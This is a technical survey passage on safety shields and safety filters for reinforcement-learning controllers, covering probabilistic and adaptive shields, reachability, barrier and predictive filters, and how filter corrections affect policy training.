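Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Their counterexample amounts to a cart sent down the left or the right track by a coin toss. On each track the policy can stop or crash, and the specification allows a 50 per cent chance of a crash. A policy that crashes on only one track, whichever it is, meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with such policies must permit a crash on both tracks, since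 it has no information about what the policy would have done on the other one. It will therefore also permit a policy that always crashes.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that enforce the limit and could not permit any more policies without breaking it. In the example, such a shield permits a crash on only one track. They can build these shields step by step from records of past decisions, but a permissive shield may need a very large number of records.

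Another solution, proposed by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, requires more information from the learner. They treat the permitted risk as a budget. At each step, the learner specifies how much risk it would be allowed in each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these amounts must not exceed the remaining budget. With a budget of 0.5, the learner can allow a guaranteed crash on the left track and none on the right, or the reverse, but not a guaranteed crash on both. They prove that every policy their shield admits is safe, and that it admits every safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that receive no information about the policy's plans for the other track.

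The earlier *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave strict guarantees during training but required engineers to know how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate a range for each transition probability from sampled data and plan for the worst values in these ranges. Their guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges.

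### Shields under partial observation

All these shields need to know the state. Suppose the cart's sensor gives the same reading at two cells as at three. At speed 1, accelerating is safe from three cells but not from two, so the shield has to forbid it. In general, the shield tracks every state the system could be in, given its past actions and sensor readings, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. This set of states is called the belief support. Updating it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

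A system with N states has up to 2ᴺ − 1 belief supports, which makes the computation much harder. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) needed 6,314 seconds to compute a shield for a 257-state maze and ran out of time on a 401-state one. They then split the mazes into regions, computed a shield for each region, and permitted only actions that all regional shields allowed. This reduced the time to 1,504 seconds for the smaller maze and allowed them to compute a shield for the larger one in 1,605 seconds.

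The difficulty of computing a shield depends on both the number of states and how many of them look alike to the sensors. In another task, the model had 10,368 states, but computing a single shield for the whole model took only 1,510 seconds.

### Adaptive shields

A shield computed from a cautious model stays cautious even when experience shows that the environment is milder. Adaptive shields loosen as the model improves. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a train approaching a point it must not pass, which is the cart's problem in continuous form. The train's actual acceleration is s times the commanded one plus an offset c, and nobody knows s and c exactly. If the strongest braking command is B, the shield can count on a deceleration of

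(lowest possible s) × B − (highest possible c).

Suppose B is 5 m/s² and engineers initially know only that s is at least 0.6 and c is at most 0.5 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration is then 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m/s the shield has to allow 20 metres for stopping. If measurements later show that s is at least 0.95 and c is at most 0.25 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration rises to 4.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 11 metres. Engineers prove the rule safe once for all values of the bounds, so they don't need a new proof when the bounds change during operation. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic.

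*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a probabilistic shield using the learner's experience. Engineers specify which transitions are possible. The algorithm estimates a range for the probability of each transition and, by default, recomputes the shield after every 1,000 training runs. If an action's risk could be between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

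The tests covered five simulated environments, with each set-up repeated 100 times. In one environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that is dangerous at every step. Without a shield, the trained policy reached an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of runs. With the cautious adaptive shield it never did, but it earned only about half the reward. In another environment, a craft has to visit checkpoints without falling into a gravity well. The shield reduced unsafe runs from 99.2 to 3.9 per cent and the average reward from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield computed from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.9 with 4.5 per cent of runs unsafe, so much of the loss came from uncertainty about the probabilities rather than the danger itself.

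These shields did not always keep the risk below their threshold of 5 per cent. In an aircraft-avoidance task, 8.3 per cent of the final policy's runs were unsafe. Often no action in that task met the threshold, and the shield had to fall back on the least risky ones. In the two-road task, when the shield looked ahead only 75 steps, the learner took the dangerous road and the share of unsafe runs rose back to 40.1 per cent.

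A cautious shield can also prevent its own improvement. It blocks actions whose effects are unknown, so the learner never collects the data that would show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the algorithm take a random action on 5 per cent of training steps without consulting the shield. This led to better routes in two environments, but the random actions remove any strict safety guarantee during training. In three environments, the reward also fell temporarily after the shield changed, while the learner adapted to the new set of permitted actions.

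### Dependence on the model and the size of the problem

As with other wrappers, a shield's guarantees hold only if its model of the environment is right. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the proof does not cover such an event. Engineers also need a function that translates sensor readings into model states, and wrong readings can cause errors in a shield as easily as in any other monitor.

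Writing a model takes effort and expertise. Pranger and Könighofer give this as one reason few reinforcement-learning researchers use shields. Their software generates the model automatically, but only for a family of grid worlds.

Other researchers replace much of the model with a critic, a trained component that estimates risk. The guarantee of *ProSh* (2025) depends on its critic's accuracy, and its theory concentrates on environments without chance events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will end safely. They report considerably safer training on simulated navigation tasks than with a shield that looks only a step or so ahead. But such a critic is a learned component inside the wrapper, so it reintroduces the assurance problem that Bloomfield and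 Rushby's conventional monitors are meant to avoid.

Computation is the other limit, because each moving object multiplies the number of states. A cart with three speeds on a track of 1,000 cells has 3,000 states. Two such carts that must avoid each other have 9 million, and three have 27 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists states one by one, which restricts it to small models.

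A machine with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states. Engineers can divide them into cells, as with the cart, but if six variables describe the machine, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 64.

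## Safety filters for continuous motion

The cart in the shield's table could only slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, but real brakes can apply any force up to their limit. A safety filter uses this range to change a proposed command only as much as safety requires.

An ideal filter would keep the system in the constraint set for ever while minimizing the total change to the policy's commands,

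∫ ‖u(t) − p(t)‖ dt,

where p(t) is the proposed action at time t and u(t) the executed one. Wabersich and colleagues explain that engineers can rarely build this filter, because it would have to know every future proposal in advance. They describe three practical approximations, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters.

### Invariance as the common basis

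All three filters keep the system inside a control-invariant set. Nagumo's theorem (1942) gives a test for whether a system stays in a set. Suppose a smooth function h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and is not flat anywhere on the edge. The system never leaves the set if and only if dh/dt is at least zero at every point on the edge.

For the cart, a suitable function is

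h = d − v²/10,

which is the number of metres the cart would have to spare if it braked fully now. Let u be its acceleration towards the wall, which can lie anywhere between −5 and 5 m/s². The distance d changes at the rate −v and the speed v at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/5.

If the cart is on the edge of the set and moving towards the wall, this rate is non-negative only when u is −5, which means full braking. All three filters require full braking there, but they differ in how they find the set and in what they do before the system reaches the edge.

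### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set. Engineers first define a margin l(x), which is negative in every state x that breaks a safety rule. The cart's margin is its distance from the wall. The value of a state is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best from now on:

V(x) = max over all control sequences of ( min over all future times t of l(x(t)) ).

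From 15 metres at 10 m/s, the cart can stop with 5 metres to spare, so the value is 5. From 8 metres at the same speed, the cart is certain to crash, and the value is −2. The safe set is the set of all states with a value of at least zero.

For a cart moving towards the wall, V is the same as h. Most machines have no such formula, so a program computes V numerically on a grid of states before the machine starts work. It solves the equation

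0 = min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u) },

where f(x, u) now stands for the rate at which the state changes and ∇V for the slope of V. The first term prevents the value from exceeding the present margin. The second says that the best available action keeps the value constant until the margin reaches its lowest point.

To allow for disturbances, engineers add an opponent, as with shields, that picks the worst disturbance w within a stated range. The second term then becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over w of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w). Suppose bumps and slopes can change the cart's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The cart's guaranteed braking is then only 4 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/8. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the value drops from 5 to 2.5.

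During operation, the filter only has to look up the value of the current state. If the value is positive, the filter executes the action the policy proposes. Otherwise it executes the action that raises the value fastest, which for the cart is full braking.

This rule assumes that the filter checks the state continuously. A cart at 10 m/s that accelerates fully for a tenth of a second loses 2.05 metres of value, half from the distance it covers and half from its longer stopping distance. If its controller acts ten times a second, the filter has to override while the value is still about 2 metres. Wabersich and colleagues use a similar buffer to allow for numerical errors in V.

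As with shields, the main limitation is that each added state variable multiplies the size of the grid. For a pendulum with two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues needed about 20,000 grid points and a minute on a laptop. Splitting a system into loosely connected parts helps, but even with such shortcuts, updating the safe set for one simulated drone with ten state variables took more than three minutes on average.

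### Control barrier functions

A filter that overrides only at the edge can switch back and forth like an unlatched Simplex monitor. A control barrier function makes the change gradual by limiting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The cart may use up its spare distance quickly when it has a lot and must do so more slowly as it runs out. When h is zero, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the set is invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

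Substituting the cart's rate of change gives −v − vu/5 ≥ −αh. For a cart moving towards the wall, this rearranges to

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

Suppose the cart is 15 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Then h is 15 − 10 = 5. With α = 1, the limit is 5(5/10 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the filter replaces +2 with −2.5. With α = 2, the limit is 5(10/10 − 1) = 0, so the filter replaces +2 with 0 and the cart coasts.

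A small α therefore makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large one gives the policy more freedom but requires harder braking later. If the policy always proposes to coast at 10 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 20 metres when α is 1 and at 15 metres when α is 2. As α grows, this point approaches 10 metres, where only full braking can prevent a crash.

Very large values of α are unsafe if the filter acts only at intervals. When the cart is 11 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, α = 20 permits full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 9.975 metres from the wall and needs 11.025 metres to stop. The proof of invariance assumes that the filter adjusts continuously, so controllers that act in steps need a modified condition.

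Most machines have several motors, so the filter has to choose among many combinations of commands. It solves

minimize ½‖u − p‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here f(x) is how the state would change without any command, and g(x)u is the effect of the command. This form assumes that the effect is proportional to the command, which holds for many machines. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that filtered its pilot's commands while flying at about 100 km/h, using only its onboard computer.

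Engineers must first find a suitable h, which is difficult. They have to show that in every state of the set, some command the machine can carry out satisfies the condition. For the cart this is easy, because the limit never falls below −5 m/s² while h is at least zero. Wabersich and colleagues describe finding a good method for complicated machines with limited actuators as an open research question.

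### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the whole safe set. At every step it looks for a plan of N actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe:

minimize ‖u₀ − p‖ over u₀, …, u_N₋₁, subject to

- x₀ is the current state, and each next state is xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ);
- every state lies in the constraint set and every action is within the machine's limits;
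- the last state, x_N, lies in a terminal set that is control invariant.

The filter executes only the first action, u₀, and makes a new plan at the next step. If a valid plan can start with the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. The machine must be able to carry out the rest of each plan, though it may never do so.

The guarantee follows by induction, as it does for Simplex. After the machine executes the first action of a valid plan, the remaining actions still lead to the terminal set. Because that set is invariant, one more action can keep the machine inside it, which completes a new plan of N steps. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The states from which a valid plan exists form a control-invariant set, even though nobody has computed its boundary.

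Engineers prepare only the model and the terminal set in advance. For the cart, the terminal set can be the states in which it stands still on its own side of the wall. In a plan of 10 steps of 0.1 seconds each, the cart can slow by at most 5 m/s, so the filter would find no valid plan for a cart moving at 10 m/s, even if the wall were a kilometre away. A plan of 25 steps would give the cart enough time to stop. In tests on the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that longer plans enlarged the safe set until it matched the largest possible one.

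The predictive filter resembles the implicit Simplex monitor, but it searches through many possible manoeuvres instead of simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre. It can therefore allow more actions, but it has to solve an optimization problem while the machine is moving. For the pendulum, this took several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other filters needed.

### The three filters compared

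The table shows what each filter would do when the cart is moving at 10 m/s. The reachability filter overrides when the value falls to 2.05, and the predictive filter plans 25 steps ahead. Accelerations are in m/s².

| Distance and proposal | Reachability | Barrier, α = 1 | Barrier, α = 2 | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m, accelerate at 2 | +2 | −2.5 | 0 | +2 |
| 10.5 m, coast | −5 | −4.75 | −4.5 | about −2.5 |

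At 15 metres, the barrier filter changes a proposal that is still safe, because it limits how fast the cart may use up its spare distance. At 10.5 metres, the predictive filter brakes half as hard as the reachability filter, because it makes the smallest correction that still leaves the cart a way to stop. The cart will then have to brake fully from the next step on.

Wabersich and colleagues compared the filters on a pendulum that has to stay nearly upright. The motor can exert at most 3 newton-metres of torque, while gravity exerts about 5.9 at the largest permitted angle, so a pendulum at rest there will fall. For six seconds, the incoming commands pushed the pendulum at full force in alternating directions. All the filters kept it safe. A simple switching filter made the motor command jump rapidly, and the reachability filter caused fewer jumps. The barrier filter eliminated jumps except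 where the incoming commands themselves jumped, but its safe set was smaller. The predictive filter made the smallest total correction when it planned 20 steps ahead and the largest when it planned only 2.

Because they knew all the commands in advance, they could also compute the ideal filter. It overrode the commands for about the first two seconds and then left them alone. This put the pendulum in a state from which it could withstand the later pushes. The ideal filter corrected the commands far less than any of the practical filters did, and the differences among the practical filters were small by comparison. When the policy's proposals aren't known in advance, a filter will often intervene more than necessary.

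### Disturbances and model error

All the calculations so far depend on the model of the cart. Barrier filters have some built-in tolerance of errors. Suppose the model's errors change dh/dt by at most e. If the filter still enforces its condition according to the model, the system stays in the slightly larger set where

h ≥ −e/α.

With an error of 1 metre per second and α = 1, the cart could overrun the boundary of its safe set by up to 1 metre. This bound holds only if the cart can carry out the commands. Beyond the boundary, the condition requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, so engineers would have to keep some braking power in reserve and set the boundary far enough from the wall to make an overrun harmless. Wabersich and colleagues describe a two-wheeled Segway robot that slightly exceeded its tilt limits despite a barrier filter, because the model was inaccurate. After the engineers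 corrected the model with data, the robot stayed within the limits.

Predictive filters have no such built-in tolerance, so engineers usually add it by tightening the constraints, for example by requiring the plan to stop the cart half a metre short of the wall. It is hard to calculate how large the margins must be, and margins that are too large can make a robot useless. In one experiment, a four-legged robot did not move until its designers reduced the uncertainty that its barrier filter assumed.

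Data can make the margins smaller without guesswork. A common method is Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function from measurements and also estimates how uncertain it is at each point. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined this method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Their system measures the difference between a drone's actual and predicted acceleration. It then estimates a range for this disturbance in every state,

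estimated disturbance ± z × its standard deviation,

with z chosen so that the range contains the true disturbance with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. The program computes the safe set for the worst disturbance in this range, and recomputes it as more data arrive.

The 95 per cent applies to each state separately, so it does not cover a whole flight. The threshold of a probabilistic shield has the same limitation. Wabersich and colleagues note that bounds covering all states at once exist but can be too cautious for practical use.

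Conditions may change while the safe set is being recomputed, so Fisac and colleagues added a check that runs during flight. It compares new measurements with the range used to compute the current safe set. If confidence in that range falls too low, the check overrides the policy, even when the system is far from the edge of the set.

They propose two versions of the check. The global version estimates the probability that the range is right everywhere on at least one contour between the drone and the edge. A contour is a set of states with the same value V, like a line of equal height on a map. One such contour is enough, because the safe controller can keep the drone from crossing it. This estimate takes a lot of computation, so they also designed a local version, which estimates only the probability that the range is right in the current state. The local version is fast enough for a drone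 but gives no guarantee for the rest of the flight.

They tested the framework on small drones trained by reinforcement learning to follow a changing target height. In one experiment, the policy's parameters all started at zero, so it first let the drone fall. The filter switched the motors to full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. It continued to intervene often, which slowed the learning, but the drone never crashed and was roughly following its target after about 60 seconds.

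In another flight, the drone recomputed its safe set after only 10 seconds of data, and the new set was too large. The local check detected that the measurements did not fit and kept the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds, the drone had enough data for a better set and resumed its task.

In the clearest test, the researchers switched on a fan during the flight, a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check running it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the affected area. These experiments show that monitoring the model can prevent crashes that a fixed safe set would allow. They covered only vertical motion, with two state variables and a motion-capture system measuring the drone's position, so they did not test the method with large grids or poor sensors.

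### When the optimization has no solution

A disturbance can still push a machine out of its safe set. Suppose the cart skids and ends up 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. Then h is −1, and with α = 1 the barrier condition requires u ≤ −5.5 m/s². The brakes can reach only −5 m/s², so no permitted command satisfies the condition. A predictive filter can't find a safe plan either, because the cart can no longer stop in time.

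The software still has to send some command. One solution is to allow violations at a price. In a predictive filter, engineers add a slack variable ξᵢ to each step, which measures how far the plan breaks the constraints there, and minimize

‖u₀ − p‖ + Σᵢ (ξᵢ² + ρξᵢ).

If ρ is large enough, the softened filter chooses the same action as the original whenever a fully safe plan exists, and uses the slack only when none does. No such plan exists for the cart at 9 metres, so the filter would brake fully, and the cart would hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

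The softened filter always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe, and nothing guarantees that the machine will return to its safe set. Wabersich and colleagues describe research that combines predictive filters with barrier functions to make recovery more reliable. They also report an experiment in which a human driver steered a miniature race car safely for four seconds and then deliberately tried to leave the track. The filter, which used slack variables, kept the car on the track.

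A reachability filter can always send a command, because some action is always the best available, but outside the safe set that action only limits the damage. If engineers assume very large disturbances, the safe set may be empty, and the filter would then always override the policy.

### Filters learned from images and data

Some safety rules are hard to write as formulas. For example, a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but nobody has a simple equation for how a soft bag moves. In such cases, engineers can train the filter instead of deriving it from an equation.

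The starting point is the value function from reachability. In discrete time it satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

which means that a state is only as safe as the worse of its present margin and the best state it can lead to. Instead of solving this equation on a grid, a reinforcement-learning algorithm can train a neural network to approximate it. The result is a safety critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the value that remains after action a. The network can handle far more variables than a grid, but its estimates can be wrong, like those of the critics in learned shields.

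*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to camera images. One network compresses the images into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene. Another predicts how this state changes after each action. People label which recorded images show failures, and a third network learns a margin from these labels. The safety critic and a fallback policy then train on the predictions, without further risk to the robot.

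Earlier filters of this kind switched to the fallback policy whenever the critic judged an action unsafe. This prevented failures but often stopped the robot from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to correct actions gradually, as a barrier filter does. Their filter accepts an action only if it preserves a set fraction of the current safety value, such as 85 per cent. From thousands of sampled actions, it picks the acceptable one closest to the policy's proposal.

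The critic was trained on yes-or-no labels. A network trained this way tends to give almost the same margin to every safe state, with a sudden drop at the point of failure, so the critic gave little warning before an action became dangerous. The researchers added a penalty that makes the margin change more smoothly. The critic had also learned mainly from the cautious actions of the fallback policy, so its estimates for the task policy's actions were poor. The researchers corrected this by taking half of the critic's training data from a policy that was trying to do the task.

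They tested the filter on the robot arm with 20 attempts from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of attempts and lifted the bag successfully in 38 per cent. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38 per cent because the robot stalled in the other attempts. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80 per cent.

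This is good evidence that a gradual correction interferes less with the task, but much weaker evidence of safety. A filter that failed in almost 5 per cent of attempts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 60 attempts without a spill. Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter's reliance on learned components rules out formal guarantees. When no sampled action passes, the filter uses the fallback policy, which is also a trained network. The method also assumes that the cameras can show whether a failure has happened.

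In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter to avoid both failures and situations where its learned model is unreliable. They use an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next state, and treat the model as uncertain where the predictions disagree.

Training starts with some data from the real environment and then repeats a cycle. The program trains the ensemble and uses its predictions to train a filter until the filter passes a test. It then trains the control policy with the filter in place and collects new data. As the data grow, the ensemble's predictions become certain in more situations, and the next filter can permit more actions.

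The filter uses a trained network to set a linear limit on the action, w · a ≥ b, and executes the permitted action closest to the proposal. A barrier filter applies the same kind of limit but calculates w and b from h and the cart's equations. For example, if we scale the cart's acceleration so that full braking is −1 and full acceleration is +1, the earlier limit of −2.5 m/s² becomes a ≤ −0.5, with w = −1 and b = 0.5.

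Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundredfold reduction in failures during training compared with established methods, on a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot. Their definition of safety is weaker than invariance. It requires that

P(the system stays safe and the model stays certain for T steps) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small permitted risk. The horizon T is finite, as in many probabilistic shields, and depends on the discount factor used to train the filter. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps on average, or 10 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second.

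Even this weaker condition applies to the model's predictions, so it holds for the real machine only if the model is accurate wherever the program treats those predictions as certain. Like a monitor that relies on a network's own uncertainty, the filter will miss a danger if all the networks in the ensemble make the same mistake.

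## What a learner is taught when its actions are corrected

A safety filter keeps a cart from hitting a wall by replacing the policy's command to accelerate with a command to brake. If the policy is still training, the correction may also change what it proposes next time, depending on how the training algorithm handles the correction.

### Three senses of "inside the learner"

The claim that a wrapper changes nothing inside the learner can refer to three things. The first is the learner's proposals, the actions its policy outputs in each state before any check. The second is what the learner's networks encode. Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, the critic, which estimates q(x, u), the expected total reward after action u in state x. If the networks encoded the danger, the critic would, for example, assign a low value to accelerating close to the wall. The third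 is the parameters θ and the updates that change them.

A learner can propose safe actions without having learned about the danger. For example, a policy may propose gentle driving only because it saves energy, while its critic holds no information about crashes. The learner's parameters also change throughout training, whether or not its proposals become safer.

Engineers usually freeze the parameters after training, which makes the policy a fixed function. A wrapper added at this stage changes none of the three and only affects which states the policy encounters. This argument doesn't cover a wrapper used during training, because the parameters are still changing then.

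### The argument step by step

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, state the conclusion in a sentence. Because a shield enforces safety on the filtered action, the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee, and engineers have to keep the shield after training. Könighofer and colleagues likewise say that shields guarantee safety for as long as the system uses them. Neither passage explains what happens to the parameters, but a reconstruction of the full argument could run as follows:

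1. A wrapper acts on executed actions. It does not alter the proposal or the network that produced it.
2. During training, parameters change only through the training objective, such as the expected total reward J(θ).
3. An unmodified wrapper adds nothing to this objective that separates a safe proposal from the unsafe ones it corrects to the same action.
4. Training therefore has no pull from those unsafe proposals towards the safe one.

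The first premise follows from the definition of a wrapper, and the second describes how gradient-based training works, so only the third needs testing.

Many engineers see the separation between wrapper and learner as an advantage because they can retrain the learner without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, warns that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions for doing this. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learner may not need to learn what its shield already enforces, so its reward function can be simpler. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that researchers mostly treat shielding as independent of the controller, and leaves open how a shield could improve the learner's training.

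### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, state the third premise precisely for filters that execute the closest safe action. When the cart is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, the barrier filter with α = 1 permits an acceleration of at most −2.5 m/s². The filter therefore changes proposals of −1, +2 and +4 m/s² to −2.5 m/s², and the cart reaches the same next state and earns the same reward in all three cases. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

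For machines with several motors, they assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one without dents or holes. Let b be an action on the edge of this set and n a direction pointing straight out of the set at b. The filter maps every proposal b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to b. An accurate critic must therefore satisfy

q(x, b + ζn) = q(x, b),

which means that its estimate is flat in the direction n.

The flatness matters because some algorithms use the slope of the critic to train the policy. For a policy that outputs a single action in each state, the update follows

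∇J(θ) = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇q(x, u) ].

The first factor is how each parameter affects the proposal, and the second is how the expected reward would change if the proposal changed slightly. At 15 metres, the second factor is zero for every proposal above −2.5, so this state contributes nothing to the update. The policy will keep proposing +2 there unless updates from other states happen to change it.

With several motors, aliasing may remove only part of the signal. Suppose a second motor moves the cart sideways and the filter limits only the cart's motion towards the wall. The filter changes a proposal of (+2, +1) to (−2.5, +1), and the critic can still learn which sideways command is best. If the filter also limits the sideways command, it may correct both parts, and the critic's value estimate is then flat in both directions.

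To illustrate the effect, Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and then updated a proposed action 50 times. Without a filter, the proposal moved to the best action, which was safe, but with the filter it settled on an unsafe action. Even after correction, that action was not the best safe one, so aliasing can also reduce performance.

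### Filter in the environment or in the policy

One of the two ways to include a filter in training is to treat it as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action and receives a state and a reward, just as it would without a filter, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to change. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that algorithms which converge in an ordinary environment also converge with a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same kind.

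The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The combined policy then outputs only safe actions, and the training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the corrected action. Engineers call such a filter a differentiable projection layer.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable reward is the same in both set-ups. One step of their proof bears on the third premise. To convert a policy that outputs only safe actions into one for the filtered environment, they replace each safe action with any proposal that the filter maps to it. Every choice earns the same reward. If the best executed action is −2.5 and the filter maps +4 to it, proposing +4 earns as much as proposing −2.5. The reward would not favor the safe proposal even if the algorithm had a perfect critic and unlimited data.

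The cart shows how far apart the two policies can be. The fastest safe way to reach the shelf is to accelerate until the edge of the safe set and then brake fully. A policy can learn to time the braking itself. But with a reachability filter that brakes at the edge, a policy that always proposes full acceleration delivers just as quickly, even though it would hit the wall at full speed without the filter.

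A projection layer does not solve the problem, because the filter reappears in the chain rule. If Φ is the filter, the effect of the parameters on the executed action is

∇Φ(x, u) · ∇π(x).

For the cart at 15 metres, Φ(u) is the smaller of u and −2.5. Its slope is 1 below −2.5 and 0 above. With the sideways motor added, ∇Φ becomes a matrix:

| | Change in proposed forward command | Change in proposed sideways command |
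|---|---|---|
| Change in executed forward command | 0 | 0 |
| Change in executed sideways command | 0 | 1 |

Such a matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it turns changes in two directions into changes in only one. The critic evaluates only safe actions, so it can be accurate about them, but what it has learned about the forward command cannot pass back through the layer to the network.

A projection layer gives the same safety guarantee for executed actions as an external filter, and depends on the same model. The guarantee does not cover the network in front of the layer, so an engineer who removes the layer loses the guarantee, just as one who switches off an external filter does.

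The choice between the two set-ups makes no difference for algorithms that use random policies and learn a value for each state but not for each action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for these algorithms, every update is identical in both set-ups.

### Correction penalties

The simplest way to restore the missing signal is a correction penalty. It subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with the distance between the proposed action u and the executed action u′:

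r′ = r − w‖u − u′‖²,

where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty. For the cart at 15 metres with w = 1, the charges are:

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −2.5 | 2.25 |
| +2 | −2.5 | 20.25 |
| +4 | −2.5 | 42.25 |

The four proposals still produce the same motion, but they no longer receive the same reward. At +2 m/s², the penalty increases at a rate of 9 per m/s², so training now lowers the proposal towards −2.5 m/s². The third premise, that this penalty term is missing, is false for this wrapper because the engineers have added it.

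The penalty trains the learner to choose actions that a particular filter permits, and that filter may be stricter than necessary, as it is for the cart at 15 metres. With α = 2, the filter would permit anything up to 0, and the penalties for −1, +2 and +4 would be 0, 4 and 16.

Adding the penalty to the reward also affects earlier decisions. Markgraf and colleagues write the critic's estimate as the expected task reward minus the expected total of future penalties. A cart that approaches the wall too fast will need corrections later, so the penalties lower the estimate for speeding up at steps well before the filter first intervenes.

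With a projection layer, a penalty in the reward cannot repair the rank-deficient matrix, so researchers add a separate term to the policy's training loss. One option penalizes each proposed action by its distance from the corrected action. This penalty does not account for later corrections, and it falls to zero once the proposal reaches the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate the sum of current and future penalties for each proposal. The resulting loss term bypasses the projection layer and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

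### What the penalties changed in experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, finding a short route for a robot past obstacles to a goal, and controlling a battery and a heat pump in an energy system. They used the algorithms TD3, which trains a policy that outputs one action in each state, and A2C, which trains one that outputs a probability distribution over actions. Each result combines seven training runs, tested on ten random seeds.

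The table gives the average number of corrections and the average total reward at test time, with the filter as part of the environment. It compares training without a penalty to training with one (w = 0.5). Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | Corrections, no penalty | Corrections, w = 0.5 | Reward, no penalty | Reward, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −29.3 |
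| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194.2 | 64.2 | −49.4 | −43.8 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 83.9 | 80.0 | −34.2 | −32.7 |
| Energy, TD3 | 17.2 | 0.4 | −16.1 | −20.0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170.0 | 0.5 | −177.1 | −24.6 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 199.9 | 98.3 | −66.1 | −52.8 |
| Navigation, A2C | 56.9 | 97.4 | −19.5 | −41.3 |
| Energy, A2C | 17.5 | 7.3 | −14.1 | −13.9 |

The quadrotor results fit the argument well. Without a penalty, TD3 and A2C both finished training with policies that needed constant correction, even though balancing is both the task and the safe behavior. The penalty reduced the corrections by about two thirds with TD3 and by half with A2C, and both policies earned more reward, but the results varied widely between tests.

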